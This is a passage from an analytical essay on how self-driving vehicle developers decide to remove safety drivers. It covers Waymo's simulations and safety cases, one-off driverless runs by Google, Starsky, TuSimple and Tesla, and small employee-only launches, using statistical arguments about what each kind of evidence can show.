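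A pass also depends on which scenarios are in the library. Waymo compared its library with 419 simulated collisions from takeovers in which another road user had started the conflict. The library did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Kusano and colleagues take the other 75% as a sign that the library covered most real conflicts, but 25% is a large gap for a test used to justify removing the driver. Waymo found the gap through its safety drivers' takeovers, and it loses that source of examples wherever it removes the drivers.

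Waymo checks the simulator against track tests. Before each driverless launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios with real vehicles and soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most cases, the simulated vehicle is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning that it brakes no better. This check is useful, but the simulator can pass even if the simulated vehicle brakes better than the real one in many cases. The check also leaves out crashes between vehicles, because Waymo can only run these tests with targets that a car can hit safely.

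Developers still need judgment when the pass mark is clear. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, Waymo's new software had more simulated collisions than the previous release. Waymo found that the new version braked early where the old one had passed close to the pedestrian. It considered this more cautious and changed nothing, since the software still met the standard. The explanation is plausible, but only people with access to the simulations could check it.

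In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), Myers and Saigol, who worked at the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, criticise this kind of benchmark. They object that somebody has to verify the reference driver too, and that requiring a system to beat it in every scenario could force developers to copy it. Waymo avoids the second problem by comparing results for groups of scenarios, but the first remains because Waymo built the reference driver and sets its reaction time.

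### Fatal crashes replayed in Chandler

Waymo also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with too few records and crashes unsuited to the simulation, such as those on roads with speed limits above 45 mph. They also did not substitute a simulated Waymo vehicle for motorcycles or heavy trucks. This left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles that the simulated Waymo vehicle could replace.

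An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who the client was or what the results were for. Waymo then put its simulated vehicle in place of one driver at a time, on a path that would lead to a similar collision if nobody reacted. The other road user took no evasive action, which made the simulations harsher than most real crashes. Waymo ran each simulation five times and reported the worst result.

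| Driver that Waymo replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. In the crashes that became less severe, the size of the reduction varied widely. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

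The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across oncoming traffic. A system that follows traffic rules and stays in its lane should avoid starting such crashes, and Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) gives roughly this explanation. The second row is more informative, but it covers only ten collisions in which the system had to respond to a pedestrian. The system avoided all ten, though ten successes in ten random cases would be compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

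A more basic limitation is that human crashes don't include the new kinds of crash that automated vehicles might cause. Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that the study was "strong evidence" that Waymo's system could reduce crashes, but that it assumed the system was working perfectly. He thought the new risks were probably much smaller than those from human drivers but still needed attention. Waymo replied that technical failures and fatal rear-end crashes are both rare, so they are very unlikely to coincide. That reply addresses crashes in which someone hits a vehicle that has already failed, but a failure can also cause a crash.

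The Chandler study used software from February 2021, more than three years after Waymo first removed its safety drivers, so it can't have informed that decision. The 2019 takeover data also came too late. Waymo had been developing its collision avoidance tests since about 2016, so an early version might have informed the decision, but the published results are from later launches.

### Faults and fallback

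The collision avoidance tests assume that the sensors and computers are working. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes the separate tests Waymo uses for failures. Engineers first work out what could go wrong and what the vehicle must do in response. They then test the steering and brakes, with and without faults, on a closed course and in hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which a real component runs while a computer simulates what surrounds it. They also use the closed course to check whether the simulator is realistic, for example whether a simulated vehicle stops in the same distance as a real one after braking equally hard.

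Waymo does not report how many faults it introduced or how often the vehicle reached a safe stop. This is a serious omission because fallback is the part of the safety driver's job that the vehicle must take over completely. Even a hundred safe stops in a hundred tests would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three from the previous section. A useful figure would combine the failure rate for each type of fault with how often that fault occurs on the road.

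A vehicle can also stop as intended and still cause a crash. In October 2020, a Waymo minivan with a safety driver aboard was in the middle lane of a 45 mph road in Chandler when it displayed a message along the lines of "stop recommended" and stopped without warning. A pickup behind it swerved but clipped the minivan, causing minor damage. According to the police report, the pickup had been going too fast for the conditions, although it was driving at the speed limit. Waymo told Phoenix New Times that its vehicles are designed to slow down and stop when they have a technical problem. The minivan would have passed a closed-course test that checked only whether it stopped.

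### Numerical targets

A draft international standard that Kusano and colleagues cite describes two ways to set a target. A company can set a maximum rate, such as fewer than one hazardous event in a given number of hours, or require the system to avoid any crash that a competent and careful driver would avoid. Waymo combines the two in its collision avoidance tests. For the decision to launch, it also sets maximum rates that vary by place and vehicle and give most weight to severe events. It has called these criteria "conservative" but has not published the numbers.

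Kusano and colleagues add that Waymo keeps tightening its collision avoidance targets as it moves towards full-scale service. The standard for a first launch is therefore lower than the one Waymo eventually wants to meet. This is defensible while the fleet is small, but it lets Waymo set the first target at a level the software can already reach. To rule this out, an outsider would need to see the target, the date Waymo set it and the test results.

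Myers and Saigol would give this choice to a regulator instead of the developer. The regulator would set a maximum rate for each level of severity, though the developer could still run the simulations. The vehicle would also have to follow some absolute rules, such as never colliding when everyone else behaves reasonably.

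## Safety cases and the decision to release

By the end of testing, a company has several kinds of evidence that it can't simply add together. Simulations produce crash rates, collision avoidance tests produce a pass or a fail, and fault tests produce a list of problems that engineers have or haven't fixed. Someone then has to decide whether the vehicle can drive without a person at the wheel. The usual standard is whether the remaining risk is reasonable. A company can explain its reasons in a document called a safety case.

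### What counts as unreasonable risk

Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the international standard for failures in vehicle electronics, defines risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be. A risk is unreasonable if it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can't calculate an acceptable crash rate from this definition. A companion standard, ISO 21448, applies the same test when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate, for example because a sensor can't detect pedestrians in heavy rain.

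European rules are more concrete. UN and EU regulations treat risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025). Applying this standard still requires an estimate of how often such a driver crashes.

ISO 26262 also takes into account whether people can control a hazard, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that this is a problem once the driver is gone. If the power assistance for the brakes fails, a driver can still stop by pressing the pedal harder, so engineers would rate the hazard as less serious than it is in a vehicle without a driver. A driver also keeps the vehicle within its operational design domain, for example by taking over when fog comes down. Without a driver, the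 vehicle has to recognise the fog and respond safely. A company that removes the driver therefore has to redo part of its hazard analysis, even if it changes nothing in the vehicle.

### A claim and its evidence

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles from Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety cases are older than self-driving vehicles. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues write in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) that other industries often produced such arguments only after a disaster, and cite the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform and the space shuttle Columbia.

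Waymo writes its safety case as tables, with columns for the context, argument, evidence, limitations and counterarguments. An invented entry might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the main computer fails, the vehicle stops safely, with at most one failed stop per 10 million miles |
| Context | Ten robotaxis on streets with limits up to 45 mph |
| Argument | A backup computer detects the failure and brakes |
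| Evidence | 300 staged failures on a closed course, all followed by a safe stop; one real computer failure per 100,000 miles in supervised driving |
| Limitations | Dry road, no traffic behind |
| Counterargument | Pulling over would be safer than stopping in the lane; rejected because the backup computer can't change lanes |

By the rule of three, 300 successes in 300 tests give 95% confidence that at most about 1% of stops fail. With one computer failure every 100,000 miles, that is at most one failed stop every 10 million miles, which just meets the target. A critic could object that a sudden stop in traffic might itself cause a crash, as it did in Chandler in October 2020. The table also includes no justification for accepting one failed stop per 10 million miles. Waymo's format therefore requires two subclaims for each criterion, that it is reasonable and that there is credible evidence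 the system meets it.

The last two columns are Waymo's response to a warning from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. Waymo also assigns the writing of the case to people who did not develop its tests, and a separate internal reviewer checks it for bias. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument does not mean the driving system is good.

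UL 4600 contains long lists of things developers should consider, and its definition of a loss includes damage to property and harm to animals. It also strongly recommends adding up all of a vehicle's risks, whereas carmakers usually check that each hazard is acceptable on its own. But it leaves the design process, the format of the argument and the acceptable level of risk to the company. Koopman and Widen note that under UL 4600 a vehicle is "safe" if its risk is acceptable as defined in the safety case, and the company writes the safety case. Two companies could follow the standard and accept very different crash rates, as long as each justified its choice.

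### Waymo's readiness review in 2020

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* divides the evidence into three layers. The hardware layer covers the vehicle, its sensors and its computers, and the behaviour layer covers the driving software. The operations layer covers the people and procedures around the fleet, including remote assistance, plans for dealing with crashes, and engineers on call day and night who can take vehicles off the road.

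Waymo holds a readiness review before it uses new software, makes a major hardware change, significantly expands the operational design domain or removes the safety driver. Removing the driver gets the most detailed review. Staff compare the system's predicted performance with Waymo's maximum crash rates, which are strictest for severe crashes, and then use their judgment to combine the results. The most important questions go to the Safety Board, made up of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. The board is supposed to keep commercial interests in check, but its product executives presumably also want the service to launch.

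Waymo calls its policy of starting small and expanding step by step "purposeful gradualism". In early 2020 it was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5% to 10%, or 50 to 200, were driverless. Waymo argues that it can work this way because it keeps control of its vehicles, while a carmaker loses control once it sells a car.

Waymo published this account almost three years after its first driverless tests in November 2017. The company had carried a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers since the summer of 2019, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) shows that the service opened to the public on 8 October 2020 and the account followed later that month. A later Waymo post, *Safe to Deploy*, places the publication "ahead of launching"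 the Phoenix service, but the account came out after both the public launch and the earlier rides.

Waymo was still developing its formal safety case in March 2023, when its driverless vehicles were already carrying passengers in Arizona and California. Waymo says the safety case documents methods it had used internally for years, but outsiders can't tell which of these methods existed in 2017 or what results they gave. The safety report Waymo published that year was more general.

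### The twelve criteria of 2025

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo uses in its readiness reviews. They fall roughly into three groups:

| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; traffic rules; pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; high-severity scenarios |
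| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety |

For the engineering criteria, staff work out what could cause harm, set requirements to prevent it and check that the system meets them. Some criteria depend mainly on whether staff have finished this work, so they measure how thorough the company was and give little direct evidence of how well the vehicle drives. The criteria for handling problems cover faults that are already known. Staff rate each software bug by the worst outcome it could plausibly have and set a deadline for resolving any risk that stays above "very low". After launch, they watch for new dangers and can suspend the service.

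The driving criteria include the collision avoidance tests described in the previous section. *Predicted collision risk* more directly addresses how often the vehicle would crash without a driver. Waymo estimates collisions per million miles from real and simulated collisions and near misses, and compares them with a human benchmark at each level of severity. Reviewers then consider how certain the difference from the benchmark is, whether the new software does worse than earlier versions, and how the vehicle behaves in particular kinds of encounters.

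They also consider the size of the planned fleet. In Waymo's 2019 data from Phoenix, 6.1 million supervised miles produced no severe or life-threatening collisions, real or simulated. Even if every simulation was accurate, the true rate could have been as high as one per 2 million miles. Ten robotaxis that each drive 100 miles a day would take more than five years to drive 2 million miles, but a thousand would take 20 days. The same evidence might therefore be good enough for ten vehicles but not for a thousand.

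*Impeded progress* covers vehicles that stop or slow down when they shouldn't. Waymo distinguishes a stop, from which the vehicle can recover, from a stranding, after which staff have to retrieve it. Reviewers compare the predicted rates with targets for four things:

- stops and slowdowns near fast roads
- delays to other vehicles
- trips that the vehicle can't finish, and vehicles that staff have to recover away from a depot
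- the estimated contribution of these events to collisions.

Stuck vehicles matter in the decision to remove the safety driver because a safety driver can simply move them. Crash statistics mostly omit these incidents. Koopman and Widen write that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, though none was definitively shown to have harmed anyone. A vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can still hold up a fire engine. Waymo's criterion counts delays to other vehicles but has no separate target for emergency vehicles.

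These targets also depend on fleet size. If a vehicle gets stranded once every 10,000 miles, a thousand robotaxis that each drive 100 miles a day will need ten rescues a day. An average rate doesn't show whether those ten strandings are spread across the city or happen all at once on the same street. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding blamed on a concert elsewhere in the city, which had overloaded the mobile phone network.

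### From twelve results to one decision

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can currently fully quantify the combined risk from such different sources, although UL 4600 strongly recommends calculating a total. No criterion outranks the others, and a single poor result seldom decides the outcome. Favarò and colleagues add that single events have blocked a release and restricted a running service, but they don't say which events.

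The specialists who run each method propose targets and report the results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to release the system. The board also approves the targets the system has to meet.

The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software to a few vehicles at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. If a system might cause one serious crash every 2 million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles limits the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1. The cap reduces the total harm to the public, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian who steps in front of one of these vehicles.

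Waymo says it sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. But Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets, arguing that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. For example, the paper gives the frequency threshold for the high-severity criterion only as ">X%". Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines and who makes the decision, but not how well the vehicle has to perform or how close any release came to failing.

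Other developers have published different parts of the process. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has published the structure and topics of its safety case as a tree of goals. Waymo chose tables because it finds them easier to use and maintain. Readers can see from either format how a company organises its argument, but not whether the evidence is good enough. Gatik, another trucking company, has published a framework for assessing its safety case and committed to validating its conclusions. Cruise and Waymo put most of their public emphasis on being safer than human drivers, according to Koopman and Widen.

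### Koopman's objections

Philip Koopman thinks that "safer than a human driver" is only a starting point, partly because a good average can hide a specific dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that followed an articulated bus, tracked only its front half and drove into the back half. A fleet could do this and still crash less often than human drivers. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has historically looked at patterns of dangerous behaviour rather than a vehicle's overall safety. For example, one recall concerned a driving system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

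In Waymo's reply, Favarò and colleagues cite Koopman and Widen's earlier paper on net risk and argue that a company needs to consider both average crash rates and behaviour in individual situations. Waymo's criteria support this argument because they include compliance with traffic rules and interactions with pedestrians as well as collision rates. How bad a single behaviour has to be to outweigh a good average remains in dispute, and without the targets, nobody outside Waymo can tell where the company sets that threshold.

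Koopman also doubts that the absence of unreasonable risk is a high enough standard. In his slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), he says it means only "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares it to food that isn't poisonous but that people may not want to eat. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he argued that companies should make a vehicle acceptable in several separate respects before trying to improve its safety or profits further.

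One of these respects is who bears the risk. Of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the district is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services, which may explain much of the number. Whatever the cause, an average for the whole city would not show this concentration. One of Waymo's twelve criteria covers pedestrians and cyclists, but none compares neighbourhoods.

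A good average also may not hold after the next software update, as the essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out. Waymo compares new software with earlier versions before release, which should catch many problems, but not those that its simulator models incorrectly.

Koopman's other main complaint is that companies approve their own vehicles. In slides from a talk, Koopman (2024) lists the lack of required independent technical oversight among his ethical concerns, and asks companies to state their release criteria in advance and then track the results. Waymo relies on reviewers inside the company. In 2021 it proposed to US regulators that, as a first step, manufacturers certify their own safety cases.

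Companies could publish their release criteria, as Koopman requests, without a regulator having to approve each release. Waymo already sets targets in advance, so it could publish the main ones before a review and the results afterwards. It has described its test scenarios and metrics as proprietary, but a competitor would learn very little about how the software works from the maximum acceptable rate of serious crashes in one city.

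## One-off demonstration runs and sustained driverless service

Companies publish little about how close a release came to failing, so the first public sign that a vehicle is ready is often a single trip the company announces. Google, Starsky Robotics, TuSimple and Tesla each made such a trip, but only Google's project and Tesla later ran regular driverless services.

### What one run can show

A successful run proves that the system can complete that route in those conditions at least once, but it is weak evidence of how often the system fails. Suppose a system averages one failure per 1,000 miles that would end the trip or cause a crash. Its chance of completing an 80-mile run without one is e^(−80/1,000), or about 92%. Even a system that averages one such failure every 100 miles would succeed about 45% of the time. By the rule of three, one clean run of 80 miles rules out only failure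 rates worse than about one every 27 miles.

A truck that completes its route on 92% of attempts is reliable enough to film a good demonstration, but far too unreliable for a commercial service. At that rate, ten trucks each driving the route twice a day would average 1.6 failures a day.

The company also chooses when and where to make the run. It can wait for a dry night with light traffic, make several attempts, and announce only the one that worked. A system that fails on half its runs will complete at least one of four attempts 94% of the time. To judge a demonstration, an outsider therefore needs to know how many attempts and rehearsals came before it.

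### A blind passenger in Austin

On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a car from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. The car was a Firefly, a small prototype without a steering wheel or pedals (KERA News, *Ghost Ride*, 2016). It had a top speed of 25 mph (Waymo, 2020) and drove through residential streets (Waymo, 2023).

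In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016), the engineer who invited Mahan writes that there was no police escort or test driver and that he watched from the sidewalk. The car drove in everyday traffic, handled four-way stops and a school bus, and made left turns without a green arrow. The engineer does not give the length of the route or the number of rehearsals.

Google evidently did not regard the success of Mahan's ride as a reason to take the drivers out of its other cars. Pritchard (2016) reported in *Kitty Hawk, Cape Canaveral … Austin?* that Google did not announce the ride until December 2016, when it presented Waymo as a separate company. In the meantime, Google's fleet drove another million miles with test drivers aboard. Waymo began driverless tests in Arizona about two years after the ride and opened its service there to the public almost exactly five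 years after it. Waymo did not announce a return to Austin for testing until 2023.

### Starsky's nine miles in Florida

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, ran a truck with nobody in the cab on Florida's Turnpike on 16 June 2019. The truck drove 9.4 miles at 55 mph with the road open to other traffic, according to Transport Topics' *Unmanned Starsky Robotics Truck Navigates Florida Expressway*. CCJ's *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* reported that the run took place early in the morning with an empty trailer. A month earlier, Starsky had tested on a closed stretch of expressway near Tampa, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Tests Autonomous Truck on Florida Highway* (2019).

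A remote driver about 200 miles away in Jacksonville handled the start and end of Starsky's trip, about 0.2 miles in all, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida*. He used a console with a small steering wheel and pedals. The Trucker left competitors to argue over whether the run was really "driverless". Under the strict definition it was not, because a person did some of the driving. The run was still representative of the service Starsky planned, which also depended on a remote driver.

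The 9.4-mile run was a very small sample. A system that failed once every 100 miles on average would complete 9.4 miles without a failure 91% of the time. Starsky's founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, nevertheless told CCJ that the company had beaten Waymo and nearly the whole industry. Starsky closed in early 2020 without having started a regular unmanned service.

### TuSimple's convoy in Arizona

A truck from TuSimple, a San Diego developer of self-driving trucks, made a much longer trip on the night of 22 December 2021, driving 80 miles from a railyard in Tucson to a distribution centre near Phoenix with nobody aboard. The trip took an hour and 20 minutes, and the truck handled traffic lights, slip roads and lane changes in open traffic, according to a TuSimple press release (2021). The truck reached 65 mph, according to the company's sponsored article in Trucking Dive.

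The truck had an escort:

- A TuSimple truck with people aboard drove five to six miles ahead and looked for problems such as a closed highway.
- A TuSimple van followed about half a mile behind, with staff who could order the driverless truck to stop.
- Police in unmarked vehicles also followed. Tucson Weekly mentions one police vehicle, and Transport Topics' *TuSimple Logs First No-Human Road Test* mentions several.

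TuSimple's accounts of this escort don't agree. The sponsored article describes the two company vehicles as extra precautions, beyond the published safety framework, to put people at ease. But that framework, which TuSimple (2021) completed two weeks before the run, already prohibited the truck from driving on without the survey and chase vehicles. The framework's executive summary (TuSimple, 2021) lists the police escort among the safety controls, while the sponsored article says the police had asked to come along as observers.

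The escort was therefore part of the safety argument. The survey truck's job was to detect when the driverless truck was about to leave its operational design domain. A driverless truck in regular service would have to do this without help. The van provided a second way to stop the driverless truck if its own fallback failed. Neither vehicle could have prevented the driverless truck from suddenly swerving into the next lane.

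TuSimple said in a sponsored article that it did not close roads, control traffic, trim trees, clean signs or clear debris for the run. Its marketing director, Jason Wallace, also told Tucson Weekly that the truck drove on the open road, but added that it was "not something we can do anytime we want". TuSimple had to file a detailed plan with Arizona's transportation and public safety departments, according to This Is Tucson. It had also rehearsed the whole run with a safety driver in the cab.

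Accounts differ on how often TuSimple rehearsed the run. Its safety framework required a set number of miles without an unplanned disengagement beforehand, but did not disclose the number. The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the company set a goal of 500 practice runs and completed fewer than half. A TuSimple spokesman replied that the company went ahead "after addressing any and all legitimate concerns". The company's text for a video, reproduced in Self Driving Cars 360's *The Road to Driver Out*, claims that the truck drove the route perfectly "hundreds of times". Both accounts can be true only if TuSimple made between 200 and 250 practice runs, nearly all of them perfect, or if the video's figure includes later runs.

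The difference matters statistically, since the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in the next run is about 1.2% after 250 perfect practice runs and 0.6% after 500. It matters more as evidence of how TuSimple made the decision. If the Journal's sources are right, TuSimple set a threshold in advance and then launched without reaching it. The company had been promising a run before the end of the year. Its chief executive, Cheng Lu, called the year-end an "arbitrary deadline" and said there was no reason to rush, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple watch party for driverless Ghost Rider feat left executives speechless*.

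TuSimple did repeat the trip. It announced that by early February 2022 it had completed seven driverless runs covering more than 550 miles in total, some in dense early-evening traffic (TuSimple, 2022). A system with one failure per 1,000 miles would have a 58% chance of completing all seven without a failure. In March the founder, Xiaodi Hou, said on CNBC that the company had "no unconquered technical challenges on the table".

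On 6 April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver and an engineer aboard veered left on the same highway, Interstate 10, and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was injured. According to an internal report that the Journal saw, someone had not restarted the system properly before engaging it, and the truck carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University replied that the system should have discarded the old command and should not have let anyone engage it in that state. TuSimple later changed the system to prevent this.

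The seven runs were unlikely to expose such a fault because staff followed a strict start-up procedure each time, whereas in daily service somebody will eventually skip a step.

TuSimple planned to carry driverless freight for the railway company Union Pacific from spring 2022, according to Progressive Railroading. It also planned a commercial route on the same stretch of highway in late 2024, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple prepares to exit US autonomous trucking market*. It never established a regular service. In December 2023 it announced that it was winding down its US business, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple to Wind Down US Operations, Lay Off 150 Employees*. A year later it left autonomous trucking for gaming and animation, according to Reuters' *Self-driving truck startup TuSimple rebrands as CreateAI, shifts to gaming tech* (2024).

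### Tesla's delivery in Austin

On 27 June 2025, a new Tesla Model Y drove itself from the company's factory near Austin to a customer's home, a trip of about half an hour. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that nobody was in the car and that no remote operator controlled it at any point. The route included a highway, where the car reached 72 mph, according to Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy. Tesla released a video but did not say how often it had practised the route or whether another vehicle had followed the car.

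Tesla's Austin passenger service opened the same month with observers still aboard. Tesla was evidently willing to send one car on one chosen trip with nobody aboard, but not yet to run every customer trip that way. The first public rides without an observer came about seven months after the delivery.

### Six tests for an operation

Driverless driving is more likely to be an operation than a demonstration if the company repeats the trips, customers choose the routes, the traffic is ordinary, the vehicles drive without an escort, the company publishes its driverless mileage, and it has stated in advance what would make it stop. The table applies these six criteria to Google's ride and TuSimple's seven runs.

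| Test | Google, Austin, 2015 | TuSimple, Arizona, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated trips | No, one ride | Partly, seven runs in about six weeks |
| Routes not chosen in advance | Not disclosed | No, one fixed route |
| Ordinary traffic | Yes, on residential streets | Yes, in the evening and at night |
| No escort | Yes, by the engineer's account | No |
| Published mileage | No | Yes, more than 550 miles |
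| Stated rule for stopping | No | For a single trip only |

Neither case was a sustained driverless service. TuSimple came closer in number of runs and miles driven, but its safety argument relied on an escort, which Google's car drove without.

Some of the tests need to be adjusted for the type of business. A robotaxi has to go where its passengers ask, while a freight company can make money on a single fixed route. For trucks, a better version of the second test is whether the customer's schedule determines when the truck leaves. TuSimple's runs failed this version too, because each one required coordination with the state and the police.

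A demonstration run can take place without other traffic even on a road that looks public. In June 2021 the trucking company Plus completed a 20-mile driverless run in China on a new highway that had not yet opened to other drivers, according to Adler's *TuSimple completes 39-mile driverless run in China traffic*.

The stopping rule is the hardest test to pass. TuSimple had rules for abandoning a trip. For example, a truck that lost a backup system had to reach a minimal risk condition instead of continuing to its destination. A rule for the whole programme would name a crash rate or type of incident after which the company puts the safety drivers back. TuSimple's framework lists indicators to monitor, such as near misses and software defects, but sets no such limits. A regulator could set them instead. The *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, proposed by San Francisco's county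 transportation agency (SFCTA), would have companies share performance data openly and would let regulators return an operator to an earlier stage.

### In defence of demonstrations

A single short driverless trip limits expected harm even more than a small fleet does. If TuSimple's truck had been ten times as deadly per mile as the average American vehicle, it would have been expected to cause about one death in every 115,000 runs of 80 miles.

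Once a company commits to a driverless run, its engineers must also finish work they could postpone with a safety driver aboard. Before its run, TuSimple deliberately introduced faults, checked that the truck stayed stable when it switched to backup controls, and tested separate battery packs that could keep the system running. Waymo (2017) likewise credits Firefly's redundant systems with making the Austin ride possible. The benefit is smaller if a chase vehicle can stop the truck, because staff still handle part of the fallback.

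A demonstration can also teach a company about its own organisation and about other motorists. Lu told FreightWaves that drivers slowed down to look at the empty cab and tried to film it, which the truck has to handle. Adrian Thompson, TuSimple's head of systems engineering and testing, expected the preparations to expose weak points in the company's procedures and planning. Before the run, he said in TuSimple's *Five Questions with Adrian Thompson, Vice President, Systems Engineering and Test* that he did not expect the driverless runs themselves to teach him much more about safety or reliability, because the company needed that knowledge before it could start.

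This defence is sound only if the company describes the run in the same modest terms afterwards. Waymo's engineer called Mahan's ride a "first glimpse" of a world with driverless cars, but also claimed that the car could handle even the most challenging situations. Lu, who led TuSimple at the time of its run, told WBUR (2022) that the run "demonstrates that we're safe".

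## Employee-only rides and limits on hours, weather, speed and roads

Companies that move from single driverless trips to a regular service usually start with a few vehicles, carry their own employees before customers, and keep to easier roads and hours. These restrictions limit the harm a bad system can do, but they also make it harder for the company to find out that the system is bad.

### What thirty vehicles can detect

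Suppose a company runs 30 driverless vehicles for 90 days and each one drives 100 miles a day. The fleet covers 270,000 miles. Using the 2013 death rate and the other US rates in RAND's 2016 study, the expected numbers are:

| Event in 270,000 miles | At the human rate | At ten times the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Reported injuries | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reported crashes | 0.5 | 5 |

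A system ten times as deadly as human drivers would get through 97% of such trials without killing anyone. The company would have to drive such a system about 27.5 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing even one death, and over that distance it would kill three people on average. A cap on the fleet prevents those deaths by keeping the mileage low, but the company then has too few miles to learn the death rate from the trial.

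The trial is more informative about ordinary crashes. A system with ten times the human crash rate would have at least one reported crash in more than 99% of trials, so the company would very probably notice. A system with twice the human rate would have no reported crash in about a third of trials, compared with 60% for one that matched human drivers, so a trial without a crash is only weak evidence that the system is as safe as a human driver rather than half as safe.

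Strandings are common enough to measure. If a vehicle gets stranded once every 10,000 miles, the company can expect 27 strandings in the trial and estimate the rate to within about 40%. A small launch therefore works best as a test of the service around the vehicle, and employees can take part before customers do.

### Employees as the first passengers

On 24 November 2026, Nuro, Uber and the carmaker Lucid announced driverless tests in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, according to dpa-AFX's *Uber, Lucid, Nuro Begin Robotaxi Testing In San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) summarises Nuro's announcement, in which the partners said that employees would take the first driverless rides.

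Uber's employees had been riding in these cars with safety drivers since April (Electrek, 2026), so the companies had seven months to practise bookings and pick-ups. Some of what they learned may be out of date, because the vehicles in the driverless phase have newer hardware and software. Nuro also relied on simulation and on closed-course tests in Las Vegas, where empty cars dealt with crossing pedestrians and drivers who failed to give way, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante en la Bahía* (2026).

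Tests with an empty car don't cover picking up, reassuring or rescuing a passenger. GeekRadar points out that once the driver is gone, the vehicle has to show the passenger why it stopped unexpectedly. Lucid's cabin screen can show, for example, that the car is waiting for pedestrians, and the passenger can contact support or ask the car to pull over. Employees who ride in the car can tell the company whether the explanations make sense.

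Pick-up also affects safety. If the car stops in a traffic lane, passengers have to walk further to reach the pavement and are less shielded from passing vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services in the state, discussed this danger when it approved Cruise's driverless service in *Resolution TL-19137* (2022). The commission noted that crash data omit near misses, so someone has to study video to find them. Employees can report a near miss, and engineers can then review the recording of that trip.

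A stranded car tests both the passenger and the support staff. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo stopped at a flooded junction with a customer aboard. Staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). If the passenger had been an employee, they could have noted what the screen displayed and how long each reply took, and the company could have fixed the procedure before a customer needed it.

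Companies start with employees because they can brief them before a ride and question them in detail afterwards. But an employee may find it hard to refuse a ride that managers want to promote. The company can reduce this pressure by asking for volunteers and not telling managers who declined.

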